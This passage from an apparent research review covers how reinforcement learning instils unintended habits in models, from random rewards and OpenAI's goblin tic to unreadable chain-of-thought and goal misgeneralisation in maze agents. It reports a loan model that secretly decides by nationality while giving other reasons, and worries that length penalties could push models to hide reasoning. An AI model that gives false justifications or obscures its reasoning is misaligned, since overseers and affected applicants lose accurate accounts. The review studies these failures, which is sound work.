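The size comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ordinary part of the update is large but averages to zero under random rewards, while a small push that always points the same way adds up. The accuracy results are stronger evidence. Two groups ran almost the same experiment and found effects in opposite directions, so the handful of runs on each side was probably too few.

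There is more agreement that clipping narrows the range of a model's answers. Chen and colleagues found that entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same narrowing under random rewards in small models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Narrowing helps only if a model's usual approach is a good one. OLMo2-7B-SFT writes code in 98% of its answers to MATH-500, but 21% of those answers are right, compared with 40% of the rest, so strengthening that habit would do harm.

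### Memorised problems and low starting scores

Part of the improvement may have come from the choice of test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model could do this for any of the problems in a set published after the Qwen model's release. Qwen had evidently seen many of the MATH-500 problems in pretraining, so later training might only have made it better at recalling them.

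They then trained and tested the model on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have seen. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. Similarly, in Shao and colleagues' own experiments, rewards unrelated to correctness changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points on a 2025 competition held after the training data for all their models ended.

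The starting score was also low for reasons unrelated to ability. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen model scored much higher without the standard chat formatting, and that training largely raised its score to the level it could already reach without that formatting. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers of this kind with official or standardised results and found discrepancies.

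Chen and colleagues argue that memorised problems can't fully explain the gains from random rewards. A version of Llama trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning also improved under random rewards, from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 updates, before its training collapsed. They acknowledge, though, that both the original Llama and the stronger model show signs of having been trained on MATH-500. Better evidence is that a smaller Qwen mathematics model, which may also have been trained on the problems, didn't gain as much. This suggests that prior exposure to the problems is not enough to produce the larger gains, but leaves open whether it is necessary.

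They propose instead that strong models benefit because most of their answers are already right, so random rewards do less damage. Their formula for the damage can explain why a strong model's accuracy fluctuates less, but not why it would rise. If n of the G answers in a group are right, random rewards reduce the combined advantage of the right answers by n(G − n)/G on average, before rescaling. That is all the advantage correct rewards would have given them, so on average random rewards do not make right answers more likely.

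Repeated runs show most clearly what random rewards usually do. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports eight runs with random rewards and two with correct rewards at each of 12 saved stages of a language model. Neither kind of reward changed the success rate at the earliest stage. At the other 11 stages, all 22 runs with correct rewards improved it. Of the 88 runs with random rewards, 28 improved it, 59 lowered it and one left it unchanged. After correction for the number of tests, random rewards had no reliable direction of effect at any single stage.

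A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), lists clipping, memorised test problems and model strength as competing explanations, and considers the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. A revised version of the original paper presents clipping as the explanation, while the first version left the exact mechanism to future work. *Spurious Rewards* also recommends random rewards as a routine control, because they don't favour any habit, so a habit that spreads under them must have spread for another reason.

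Yang and colleagues did not run that control, but their runs without tags serve a similar purpose. Those runs used the same algorithm, questions and rewards, and the tags then made almost no difference to how often the model searched on mathematics problems. GRPO's general tendency to favour existing habits therefore can't by itself explain why the tagged model searched so much more.

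## Habits observed in released language models

Researchers who plant a tag in the training questions know what to test for. In a released model, someone has to notice a habit before trying to infer its cause, usually without a second model trained under different rewards for comparison.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. The company began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to count those too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, increases that did not seem alarming at the time.

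The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the instructions for the one called Nerdy were to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

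This reward explained the goblins in Nerdy responses, but a third of the mentions came from other responses. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet it found that mentions without the prompt rose during training by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it.

The model's outputs also became training material. Developers often reuse answers generated during reinforcement learning for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

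OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction in Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026).

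### A faulty reward and a habit that spread

With the Nerdy prompt, the fault was in the reward. OpenAI wanted a playful style but unknowingly gave higher rewards to answers that mentioned creatures, so the model learned to mention them. The right remedy for this fault is to correct the reward.

Without the Nerdy prompt, the model received no extra reward for mentioning goblins, but it still mentioned them. This failure of generalisation differs from most of the earlier examples because the policy gave too little weight to a relevant variable, the prompt, which helps determine the right style. The key-collecting agent similarly ignored how many chests were left.

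Shared credit would produce this kind of spread. Suppose the logit of a creature word is b + n, where b applies to every response and n applies only when the Nerdy prompt is present. Both terms are active in every rewarded episode, so each update raises them equally. If training makes a rare word nine times as likely with the prompt, it makes the word three times as likely without it. OpenAI saw nearly equal proportional increases with and without the prompt, which in this illustration would mean that almost all of the change went into b. Only episodes in which creature words lowered the reward could have pushed b back down, and there were evidently too few of them.

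Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied what determines how far such a habit spreads. They fine-tuned two small models to adopt one of four habits, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's question). This produced 120 fine-tuned models. They scored each model by how often the habit appeared under its training prompt, minus the average under the other prompts.

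Habits spread further when the training prompt left the model's internal activations close to those under its default prompt. The correlation between this distance and how narrowly the habit stayed with its prompt was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. To reduce this distance, the researchers first trained a model on unrelated web text to respond under a playful prompt as it would by default. When they then trained the goblin habit under the playful prompt, it spread somewhat more, and the gap between prompts narrowed from 61.9 to 51.3 percentage points. For sycophancy, which here means confirming users' wrong solutions, the gap narrowed from 26.0 to 5.6 points.

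These models learned to mention goblins by imitation, so the study can help explain how the habit spreads, but not why reward produced it. Its measure also differs from OpenAI's. If a word goes from 1 in 100 responses to 3 in 100 under one prompt, and from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 elsewhere, its use has tripled in both settings, so it has spread fully in proportional terms. In percentage points it has hardly spread, because the increase is 2 points under the prompt and 0.02 elsewhere.

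### Why tests missed the goblins, and what the audit can establish

OpenAI contrasts the goblins with faults that cause a test score to fall or a training metric to jump. Most tests check whether an answer is right, and a "little goblin" in a metaphor doesn't make it wrong. A reader of a single answer might find the word charming. To see the pattern, someone has to know which word to count and count it across many answers. The Nerdy reward couldn't have revealed the problem either, because it tended to go up with the habit.

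The audit compared outputs from the same tasks, so it is good evidence that the reward favoured those with creatures in them, but it is less clear why. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, in which case the word would have been reinforced along with the rest of the answer. OpenAI says both that it gave high rewards to creature metaphors and that some of the playful answers it rewarded happened to contain the tic. Replacing "goblin" with a different metaphor and scoring the answer again would help to separate these explanations.

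The evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy training is weaker. A second reward that mildly favoured playful language everywhere could also have raised mentions with and without the prompt. To isolate the Nerdy reward's effect, OpenAI would have to train the same model without it, and its account describes no such run. The fixes won't show whether the habit spread this way, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together.

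A case report can rule out explanations that predict a different pattern from the one observed. OpenAI rejected the idea that the model had picked up an internet fashion, because a fashion should have affected all the personalities more evenly. But measuring how much each suspected cause contributed requires a comparison run.

### Reasoning left over from training

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that this improves results, but that the text doesn't necessarily reflect what goes on inside the model. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), an essay on an AI safety forum, proposes that much of the text is left over from training and no longer helps the model reach its answer.

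In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to recommend approving or rejecting loans. Each application listed the person's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. Training rewarded the model for approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. Afterward, it followed this rule on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications but never gave nationality as a reason. For a 65-year-old Canadian whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090, it called the deficit a minor concern. When the researchers changed only his nationality to American, it called the same deficit a sign of financial strain.

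In this task nationality determines the rewarded action, so the remarks about income are irrelevant. The essay explains how they could persist. Early in training, the model sometimes approves a Canadian by chance after writing about income, and the reward reinforces both the text and the decision. Later the model learns to answer directly from nationality. The remarks about income then have no effect on the reward, so training does not select against them.

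To test this, Arditi made the trained model answer without reasoning first. It still followed the nationality rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% when the prompt no longer asked for reasoning. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model kept roughly half to two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Arditi attributes the shortfall to the unfamiliar format.

In another test, Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, kept the reasoning fixed and switched the nationality in the application. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the reasoning strongly affected the answer when it was present, even though the model could often manage without it. A commenter suggested that the model settles on a decision first, writes a justification and then reads the decision back from the justification. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing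 Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, call writing such justifications post-hoc rationalisation. If the commenter is right, the remarks about income pass the decision on to the final answer, so "vestigial" is too strong a word for them, but they still aren't the reason for the decision.

Arditi and colleagues also trained models on other rules, including approving only people whose expenses exceeded their income. After training, models tended to cite the deciding attribute more often if citing it had correlated with correct answers before training, and less often if it had correlated with wrong ones. This supports the essay's broader claim that reward preserves whatever text accompanied success, whether or not the text caused it.

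### Would a length penalty remove it?

Another commenter objected that useless reasoning should mostly disappear if developers penalize length, reward only the outcome and test on familiar inputs. The essay's author agreed that a length penalty would probably work, and expected that the loan model would then write no reasoning.

The objection is right about the training signal. When every answer in a GRPO group is correct, useless text doesn't lower an answer's reward unless there is a length penalty, which gives the shorter answers positive advantages. But the essay advises against the penalty because it could push a model to pack hidden reasoning into fewer words. The penalty would make useless text harder to find in models trained with it, but wouldn't explain why other models produce it.

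Some of the excess length may also come from the update rule. The original GRPO divides each answer's update by the answer's length, so a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens is penalized half as much per token as one of 1,000. This encourages longer answers to hard problems, even if the extra text never accompanied a correct answer.

### Text that people can't read

Some language models' reasoning is hard to read. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces fragments of GPT-5's reasoning from an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, including a line that reads in full "Ear illusions." DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model trained with reinforcement learning, switched between English and Chinese as it reasoned.

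Sullivan and Koller show why a reward for correct answers allows this. If x is the question, z the reasoning and y the correct answer, the expected reward is

Σ_z π(z|x) × π(y|x, z).

When reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, a model can change the language of its reasoning without losing reward, as long as the correct answer stays equally likely. Such training provably sets no limit on how far the language can drift, whereas fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples does. This explains how unreadable text can persist, but not why it appears.

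Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach, and conclude that it may not be possible to keep reasoning readable without losing performance. The proof only weakly supports that conclusion, because it measures drift over the reasoning and the answer together. A model that writes ordinary reasoning and merely becomes more certain of the right answer also counts as drifting. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this, but reply that on problems people can't solve, humanlike reasoning followed by a correct answer would mean that the words had changed their meaning.

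Meta's paper *CWM* (2025) describes how reward could make gibberish more common in the output of its Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter programming model with openly available weights. Gibberish usually earns less reward, so it becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning. It can increase again later, when some attempts that contain gibberish succeed and training reinforces the gibberish too, whether or not it helped. This happened especially in software engineering tasks, where an attempt could run to 128 turns and 131,000 tokens and earned a single reward at the end.

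Meta stopped the increase in gibberish by discarding every attempt containing a token that was both rare in the vocabulary and extremely unlikely at that point, with a probability below about one in 950,000. This suggests, more strongly than the observation alone, that successful attempts had been sustaining the habit, because the filter also discarded failed attempts, which would have taught the model to avoid gibberish. But, as with Lou and colleagues' method, removing very unlikely tokens may have helped by making training more stable.

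The unreadable text in a model's reasoning may also be useful to the model. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing it considerably reduced accuracy. This is a kind of counterfactual test, but the edited reasoning is unfamiliar to the model, which could lower accuracy even if the removed text did nothing.

### Trying to produce gibberish on purpose

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes attempts to make the reasoning of two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, unreadable by changing how GRPO trained them on mathematics problems. An AI judge rated readability from 0 to 100, marking down non-English and wordy text as well as nonsense. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that studies define legibility inconsistently, so such scores are hard to compare between projects.

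Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, was the most effective change. At a temperature of 1.5, a token normally a millionth as likely as the most likely token becomes a ten-thousandth as likely. With this setting and a small entropy bonus, several runs on school problems kept or improved their accuracy while producing more and more strange tokens. At 1.3, or without the bonus, there was little or no gibberish. On a larger and harder set of problems, gibberish appeared without the bonus, and some remained when the researchers returned the temperature to 1.

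One answer about saving for a phone contained bursts of foreign script and programming terms, but the subtraction and division between them were correct and in plain English. In nearly every case, the model seemed to have learned to work around the gibberish. Certain tokens, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", recurred in runs with different random seeds, which suggests that the starting model makes some accidental habits more likely than others. Sullivan and Koller, by contrast, report that each of their runs developed its own language.

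The researchers also varied a training term that normally penalises a model for diverging from its starting version. When they reversed it to reward divergence, the model often solved the problem legibly and then repeated punctuation marks for hundreds of tokens, which was an easy way to diverge without spoiling the answer. At a temperature of 0.3, models often stayed readable even with this reward.

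Length budgets, which rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for finishing close to a stated number of tokens, did not teach it to reason both briefly and usefully. After a short training run, the model used about 270 tokens when the budget was 10 and answered 86.5% of problems correctly, compared with 88.8% when the budget was 500. With the larger budget, it sometimes invented a second problem to fill the space. In a longer run with a budget of 50, it learned to write almost exactly 50 tokens but mostly stopped doing useful calculation. As the budget gradually tightened in another run, answers shrank to about 180 tokens and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%.

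These budgets penalised answers for being too short as well as too long, so they show that a length target can reward filler, but they don't directly test the claim that a simple length penalty would remove useless text. A commenter described a similar result from training a 4-billion-parameter model to forecast events. The model's reasoning kept getting shorter, so the commenter added a penalty for falling outside a target range. A range of 600 tokens plus or minus 400 gave normal text, 1,000 plus or minus 200 gave strange language, and a target of about 1,600 gave complete gibberish. The commenter had deleted the logs, so this is an anecdote, but it is consistent with the padding in the 500-token answers.

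Another commenter suggested that models may learn to use gibberish because it is already there. That could explain why the small models apparently ignored it while Jose's larger ones did worse without it. The project's proposed test is to train fresh copies of the starting model on the strange outputs, keeping the gibberish for some copies and removing it for others, and compare how well they solve problems. This avoids cutting pieces out of a finished model's reasoning.

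## When further training removes the dependence

Whether further training stops an agent from relying on an irrelevant variable depends on what that training contains. In the two-weight illustration, the policy learned to withstand a misleading cue only from episodes that contained one, and training on a new task may not include such episodes.

### Training on a new goal

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what agents keep from earlier training. They used PPO to train agents to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small, randomly generated mazes. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and a penalty of 0.1 for every other step. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, covering every combination of three colours and four shapes. They then made eight copies of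 each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of eight red or black objects, which gave 96 more agents.

None of these training mazes contained more than one object, so the reward never determined which of two objects an agent should prefer. The researchers tested each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, some of which included a colour or shape that no agent had trained on.

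The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, similar to a chess rating, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the agent's preference in an average of 89.7% of the remaining pairs. This average covers 298 agents, including 190 from further experiments in which the training mazes could also contain a second, unrewarded object.

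Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. In one exception, an agent trained on red diamonds preferred red objects to diamond-shaped ones. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent had also favoured colour, so these results don't show that networks generally prefer shape.

An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was relevant to its new goal. The second stage of training contained no blue diamonds that could have drawn the agent away from that goal, so training did not discourage this preference.

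Old preferences could also block new ones. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. The order of training mattered when the two goals shared a feature but made little difference when they shared none.

### A model of what carries over

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates policy-gradient training on them. In its simplest form, each number is the value of one colour or shape, and an object's value v is the sum of its colour and shape values. If the object is alone in a maze, the agent reaches it with probability σ(v). Training on an object raises v until v equals 1/τ, where τ determines how random the policy remains after training.

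The table shows the simplest form's predictions if all values start at zero and every feature learns at the same speed. Values are fractions of 1/τ.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

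This is shared credit over two stages. An agent that already values red needs only half as much further learning to pursue red crosses, and it splits that learning between red and the cross shape. Brown and Young note that the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning predicts similar blocking. The value of blue doesn't fall in the second row because each update changes only the values of the features of the object in the maze.

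The full model adds a matrix that lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It has 57 adjustable settings, shared by all 298 agents. The fitted matrix gives crosses a strength of 8.9, red 4.5, diamonds 3.5 and black 1.6, which is consistent with the red-diamond agent being an exception.

The researchers measured fit with a loss that compares the predicted and observed frequencies of each outcome and is zero for a perfect prediction. For the last column, they fitted each version only to agents with one stage of training, then used it to predict the behaviour of agents with two.

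| Version | Loss on all agents | Loss on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Ignores the first stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Random guessing | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Any model that adds up feature values would have a loss of at least 0.125 on the full set, even with values fitted separately to each agent. The full model therefore closes about 89% of the gap between random guessing and the best possible model of this kind. Leaving out the first stage makes the predictions considerably worse. Leaving out the order hardly changes them, so the ordering effects, though real, account for little of the variation between agents.

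The model also suggests how to remove an old preference. If a maze contains an unrewarded object as well as the goal, each update lowers the value of that object's features in proportion to how often the agent goes to it. With the fitted τ of 0.698 and the simplifications in the first table, the model predicts that an agent trained on blue diamonds reaches a lone blue diamond 81% of the time. Further training on red crosses alone leaves that figure unchanged, but if every maze in the second stage also contains a blue diamond, it falls to about 51%. It stops there because the agent now chooses the red cross at the rate the model sets for a trained agent, so further updates change nothing.

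Those percentages are illustrative, but the researchers tested the model on agents trained with unrewarded objects. When fitted only to agents trained without such objects, the model predicted the agents trained with them with a loss of 0.154, compared with 0.366 for random guessing. The study covers one algorithm, one kind of network and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent, so these effects could be larger or smaller in other settings.

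### Moving the coin

To test how many exceptions an agent needs to see, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin lay in a random place instead of at the far right. They counted how often each agent missed the coin and ran to the end of the level. They counted deaths and getting stuck separately, so that they would not mistake a loss of skill for pursuit of the wrong goal.

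Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the number of misses, and larger shares reduced it further. The agents normally trained on 100,000 levels, so 2% would be about 2,000. The remedy is easy if someone already knows that the coin's position is the problem and can build levels that vary it. A large variety of levels had not been enough, since the original levels differed in almost everything except where the coin was.

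Two percent isn't a general threshold, however. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games based on those of Langosco and colleagues. They varied the share of levels that separated the right goal from the wrong one, from 0.001% to 10%. In the other levels, the cheese was in the top left corner in one game and on a dish in another, and chests outnumbered keys in the third. With ordinary training, agents in the corner and key games kept pursuing the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the dish game, about 1% was enough, and training for much longer helped slightly.

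Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and pursuing the wrong goal lowers the return in only a share α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most α in average return. If training stops at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible, it can end with this agent whenever α is no larger than ε. The theorem shows that this can happen but not how likely it is, because it doesn't account for which policies a network tends to learn.

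### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Instead of deciding in advance how many exceptions to include, developers can have the training process look for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this by using regret, which compares an agent's return with what was achievable:

regret = best possible return in the level − the agent's return in the level.

A mouse that runs to an empty corner has high regret, because it could have reached the cheese. In a maze where walls cut off the cheese, its return is just as low but its regret is zero. Selecting levels by low return alone could therefore fill training with impossible mazes.

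Minimax regret training aims to minimize a policy's worst regret over all possible mixtures of levels. If the agent can observe everything about its level, a perfect policy has no regret anywhere, so a policy within ε of that ideal has at most ε regret on any mixture, however rare the exceptions were in the original training set. The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't observe everything, because even the best policy may then have some regret.

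In practice, the training program stores levels with high estimated regret and returns to them often. One method, PLR, can store only levels it has come across by chance, while another, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels. In the corner game, all the tested versions of these methods learned to find the cheese when it was away from the corner in only 1% of the levels, whereas ordinary training failed at that share. The methods work by showing the agent these exceptions more often. That should help for the same reason as in the two-weight illustration, where the policy learned to withstand misleading cues much faster when they were common.

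Estimating regret is difficult because the best possible return is usually unknown. The most successful combination was ACCEL with a program that solved each maze exactly. It worked in all three games at every share of exceptions above zero, including one per 100,000 levels. Few real tasks come with such a solver, so the researchers also tested a practical substitute, the highest return the agent had achieved in each level.

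With this substitute, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the key game. Suppose a level has three chests, and the agent has never opened more than one because it spends its time collecting keys. Its usual return equals its best return so far, so its estimated regret is zero. The program therefore drops the level that the agent most needs to train on. Chests were scarce in these levels, so high returns were hard to reach by accident.

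The method also needs exceptions to find, and PLR can't create them if the training levels contain none. ACCEL succeeded without any initial exceptions only when its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. Designers therefore need a generator that can vary the misleading cue, though they don't need to know which cue it is. The reward must also be correct in the unusual levels.

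### Practising where the agent doesn't need to go

Sometimes the existing levels already include situations where the cue fails, but a competent agent never reaches them. In the coloured-cross task, for example, the background colour predicted the right move only as long as the agent went straight to the centre.

Weltevrede and colleagues, who designed that task, proposed a method called Explore-Go for sending agents to such places. Each training episode begins with a random number of steps by a policy that seeks unfamiliar situations and ignores the reward. The agent then starts from wherever this phase ends and learns only from what happens next. With Explore-Go, PPO agents trained on the coloured crosses could also handle a white background. A long exploratory phase might also reach situations that occasional random moves rarely produce, such as arriving at the door in Key2Door without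 the key.

Explore-Go discards the exploratory steps because agents such as DQN learn partly from their own predictions, which are often wrong in situations they know little about. To fit these wrong predictions, the network may have to rely on a new accidental combination, such as a colour together with a position. Explore-Go avoids much of this error because the agent pursues the goal from its new starting point and finds out what happens.

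The researchers tested this in Four Rooms, a grid of connected rooms where the agent has to reach a goal. They trained on 200 layouts and tested on 200 others. Adding a small proportion of random steps to DQN's replay buffer hardly changed the training score and slightly raised the score on new layouts, but it made the value predictions less accurate. Explore-Go raised the score on new layouts much more. A rival method that kept exploring throughout training covered more of the possible situations and actions than Explore-Go, but it scored lower on new layouts and its value predictions were less accurate.

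The exploratory steps count towards the total, so Explore-Go agents learned from less experience than the agents they beat. But PPO's training score in Four Rooms fell, and the PPO version needed more computation because a second agent did the exploring. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of accurate values. The Four Rooms test has no identified cue, so it shows only that the agents handle new layouts better. The evidence about reliance on a cue comes from the much simpler cross.

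### When noise gets in the way

More varied experience isn't always better. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) compared agents trained in a clean version of a game with agents trained in a noisy one, then tested both in the noisy one. The researchers built 60 variants of simplified Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In the noisy variants, a move could sometimes lead to a position that the normal rules don't allow. The title refers to the idea that a tennis player might learn the basics faster indoors, away from the wind.

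In several variants, agents trained on the clean game unexpectedly scored higher than agents trained under the test conditions. These results are averages over 500 agents, each trained for 1,000 episodes. The effect also appeared in versions of Pac-Man where the ghosts could teleport during the test.

Agents trained in the clean game did not always do better than agents trained in the noisy one. When they did, the two kinds of agent had mostly tried the same actions in the same situations, and there was less overlap when the noisy-trained agents did better. The success of clean training thus seems to have depended on whether it covered the situations that the agent would need.

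Most of these agents used lookup tables, which can't carry a habit over from one blue background to another as a network can, so the study provides little evidence about cues. It does show that noise has a drawback. Placing the coin at random separates it from the end wall, but random jumps around the level make the game harder to learn and may leave the coin next to the wall. Noise reduces reliance on a cue only if it breaks the link between the cue and the right action, as it did in the Frozen T-Maze.

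### Separating features inside the network

Designers can also leave the experience as it is and change how the network represents it. The most direct method is to remove the cue from the inputs, as da Costa Cunha and colleagues did in CartPole. They point out that this guarantees independence from the cue, whereas a penalty only discourages reliance on it. But the designer has to know which inputs to remove, and those inputs have to be separate from the useful ones. In an image, the same pixels show both an object's colour and its shape.

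Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), tried to separate correlated variables during training. They used simulated control tasks in which the agent controlled one of two bodies. In one task, the bodies were a narrow cart with a long pole and a wide cart with a short pole. The best movements depended on the body, but colour was a good clue to which one the agent had. The long-poled cart was blue in 95% of training episodes and green in the rest, and the short-poled cart had the opposite pattern. The researchers reversed these proportions for the test.

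Earlier methods tried to make each feature in the network independent of the others. That can't work here, because colour and body are correlated in the training data. Dunion and colleagues instead required the features to be independent once the agent's last action and a feature's previous value are known. For example, if one feature stands for colour, its previous value already gives the current colour, so knowing the length of the pole adds nothing. Conditional mutual information measures how much such knowledge adds, and it is zero when the features meet this condition.

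To push that measure towards zero, the researchers trained a second network to distinguish real sets of features from shuffled ones. A shuffled set combines one feature from the current moment with the other features from a different moment that had a similar recent history. The main network learns to produce features that make the two kinds of set look the same. In theory, the calculation should use the episode's whole history, but using a single previous step worked better because longer histories slowed learning.

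When the colours reversed, agents trained this way earned on average 77% more than agents trained with the same algorithm without the addition. They also did better before the reversal. On the cart task, when tested with 216 colours they had never seen, agents earned an average return of 692 with the method and 220 without it. Training with the method took 67% longer. The cue was sometimes wrong during training, so these results don't show how well the method would work if the cue were never wrong.

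Later methods add a prediction task to help determine which features the network keeps. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) divides an image's features into relevant and irrelevant ones, partly by predicting how the scene will change, and trains the policy only on the relevant ones. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that follow spoken or written commands. Such a robot may ignore the command and carry out whichever task was paired with the current camera view in training. The method trains the robot's network to predict future features while suppressing visual details such as the viewpoint.

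Prediction is an imperfect guide to relevance, though. The timer in *Sonic the Hedgehog* is easy to predict but useless for deciding when to jump. If the training data always pair a camera view with one task, the view helps predict what the robot will do next. A method that relies on prediction therefore needs other information about what to ignore, such as several views of the same task.

### Repairing an agent that already has the habit

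Most of these experiments tested ways to prevent the dependence. Langosco and colleagues trained a new agent on each mixture of levels. The regret methods, Explore-Go and the feature-separating method were also part of training from the start. An agent that has already learned to run past coins may be harder to correct.

Dunion and colleagues kept training their agents after the colours changed. Some of the agents without the new method eventually reached the best performance, but others never did, even though following the colour now reduced their reward. The researchers attribute these failures to overfitting to the original correlation. Several of these agents had also failed to master the task before the change, so some may simply have been poor learners.

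Networks can lose some of their ability to learn as training goes on, which is called loss of plasticity. Brown and Young mention it as a possible reason why old preferences persist and block new ones. But their agents usually recovered their scores quickly after the goal changed, so they could still learn. Their small model also reproduces the blocking without any loss of plasticity, because an agent that already prefers red gains less from learning about crosses.

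These two causes need different remedies. An agent that scores well but keeps an old preference needs episodes in which that preference lowers its reward. An agent that scores badly and isn't improving already has such episodes, so it may need more exploration or a new network. Training a fresh network on the same later experience would help tell the cases apart, because if the fresh network learns the task and the old one doesn't, the experience was sufficient.

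Language models nearly always have existing habits, because developers start from a trained model. In the tool-use experiment, the penalty for needless calls applied from the start of reinforcement learning, before the model had learned to follow the tags, so the experiment also tested prevention. OpenAI's changes after the goblins were closer to a repair, but the company made them together, so their separate effects are unknown.
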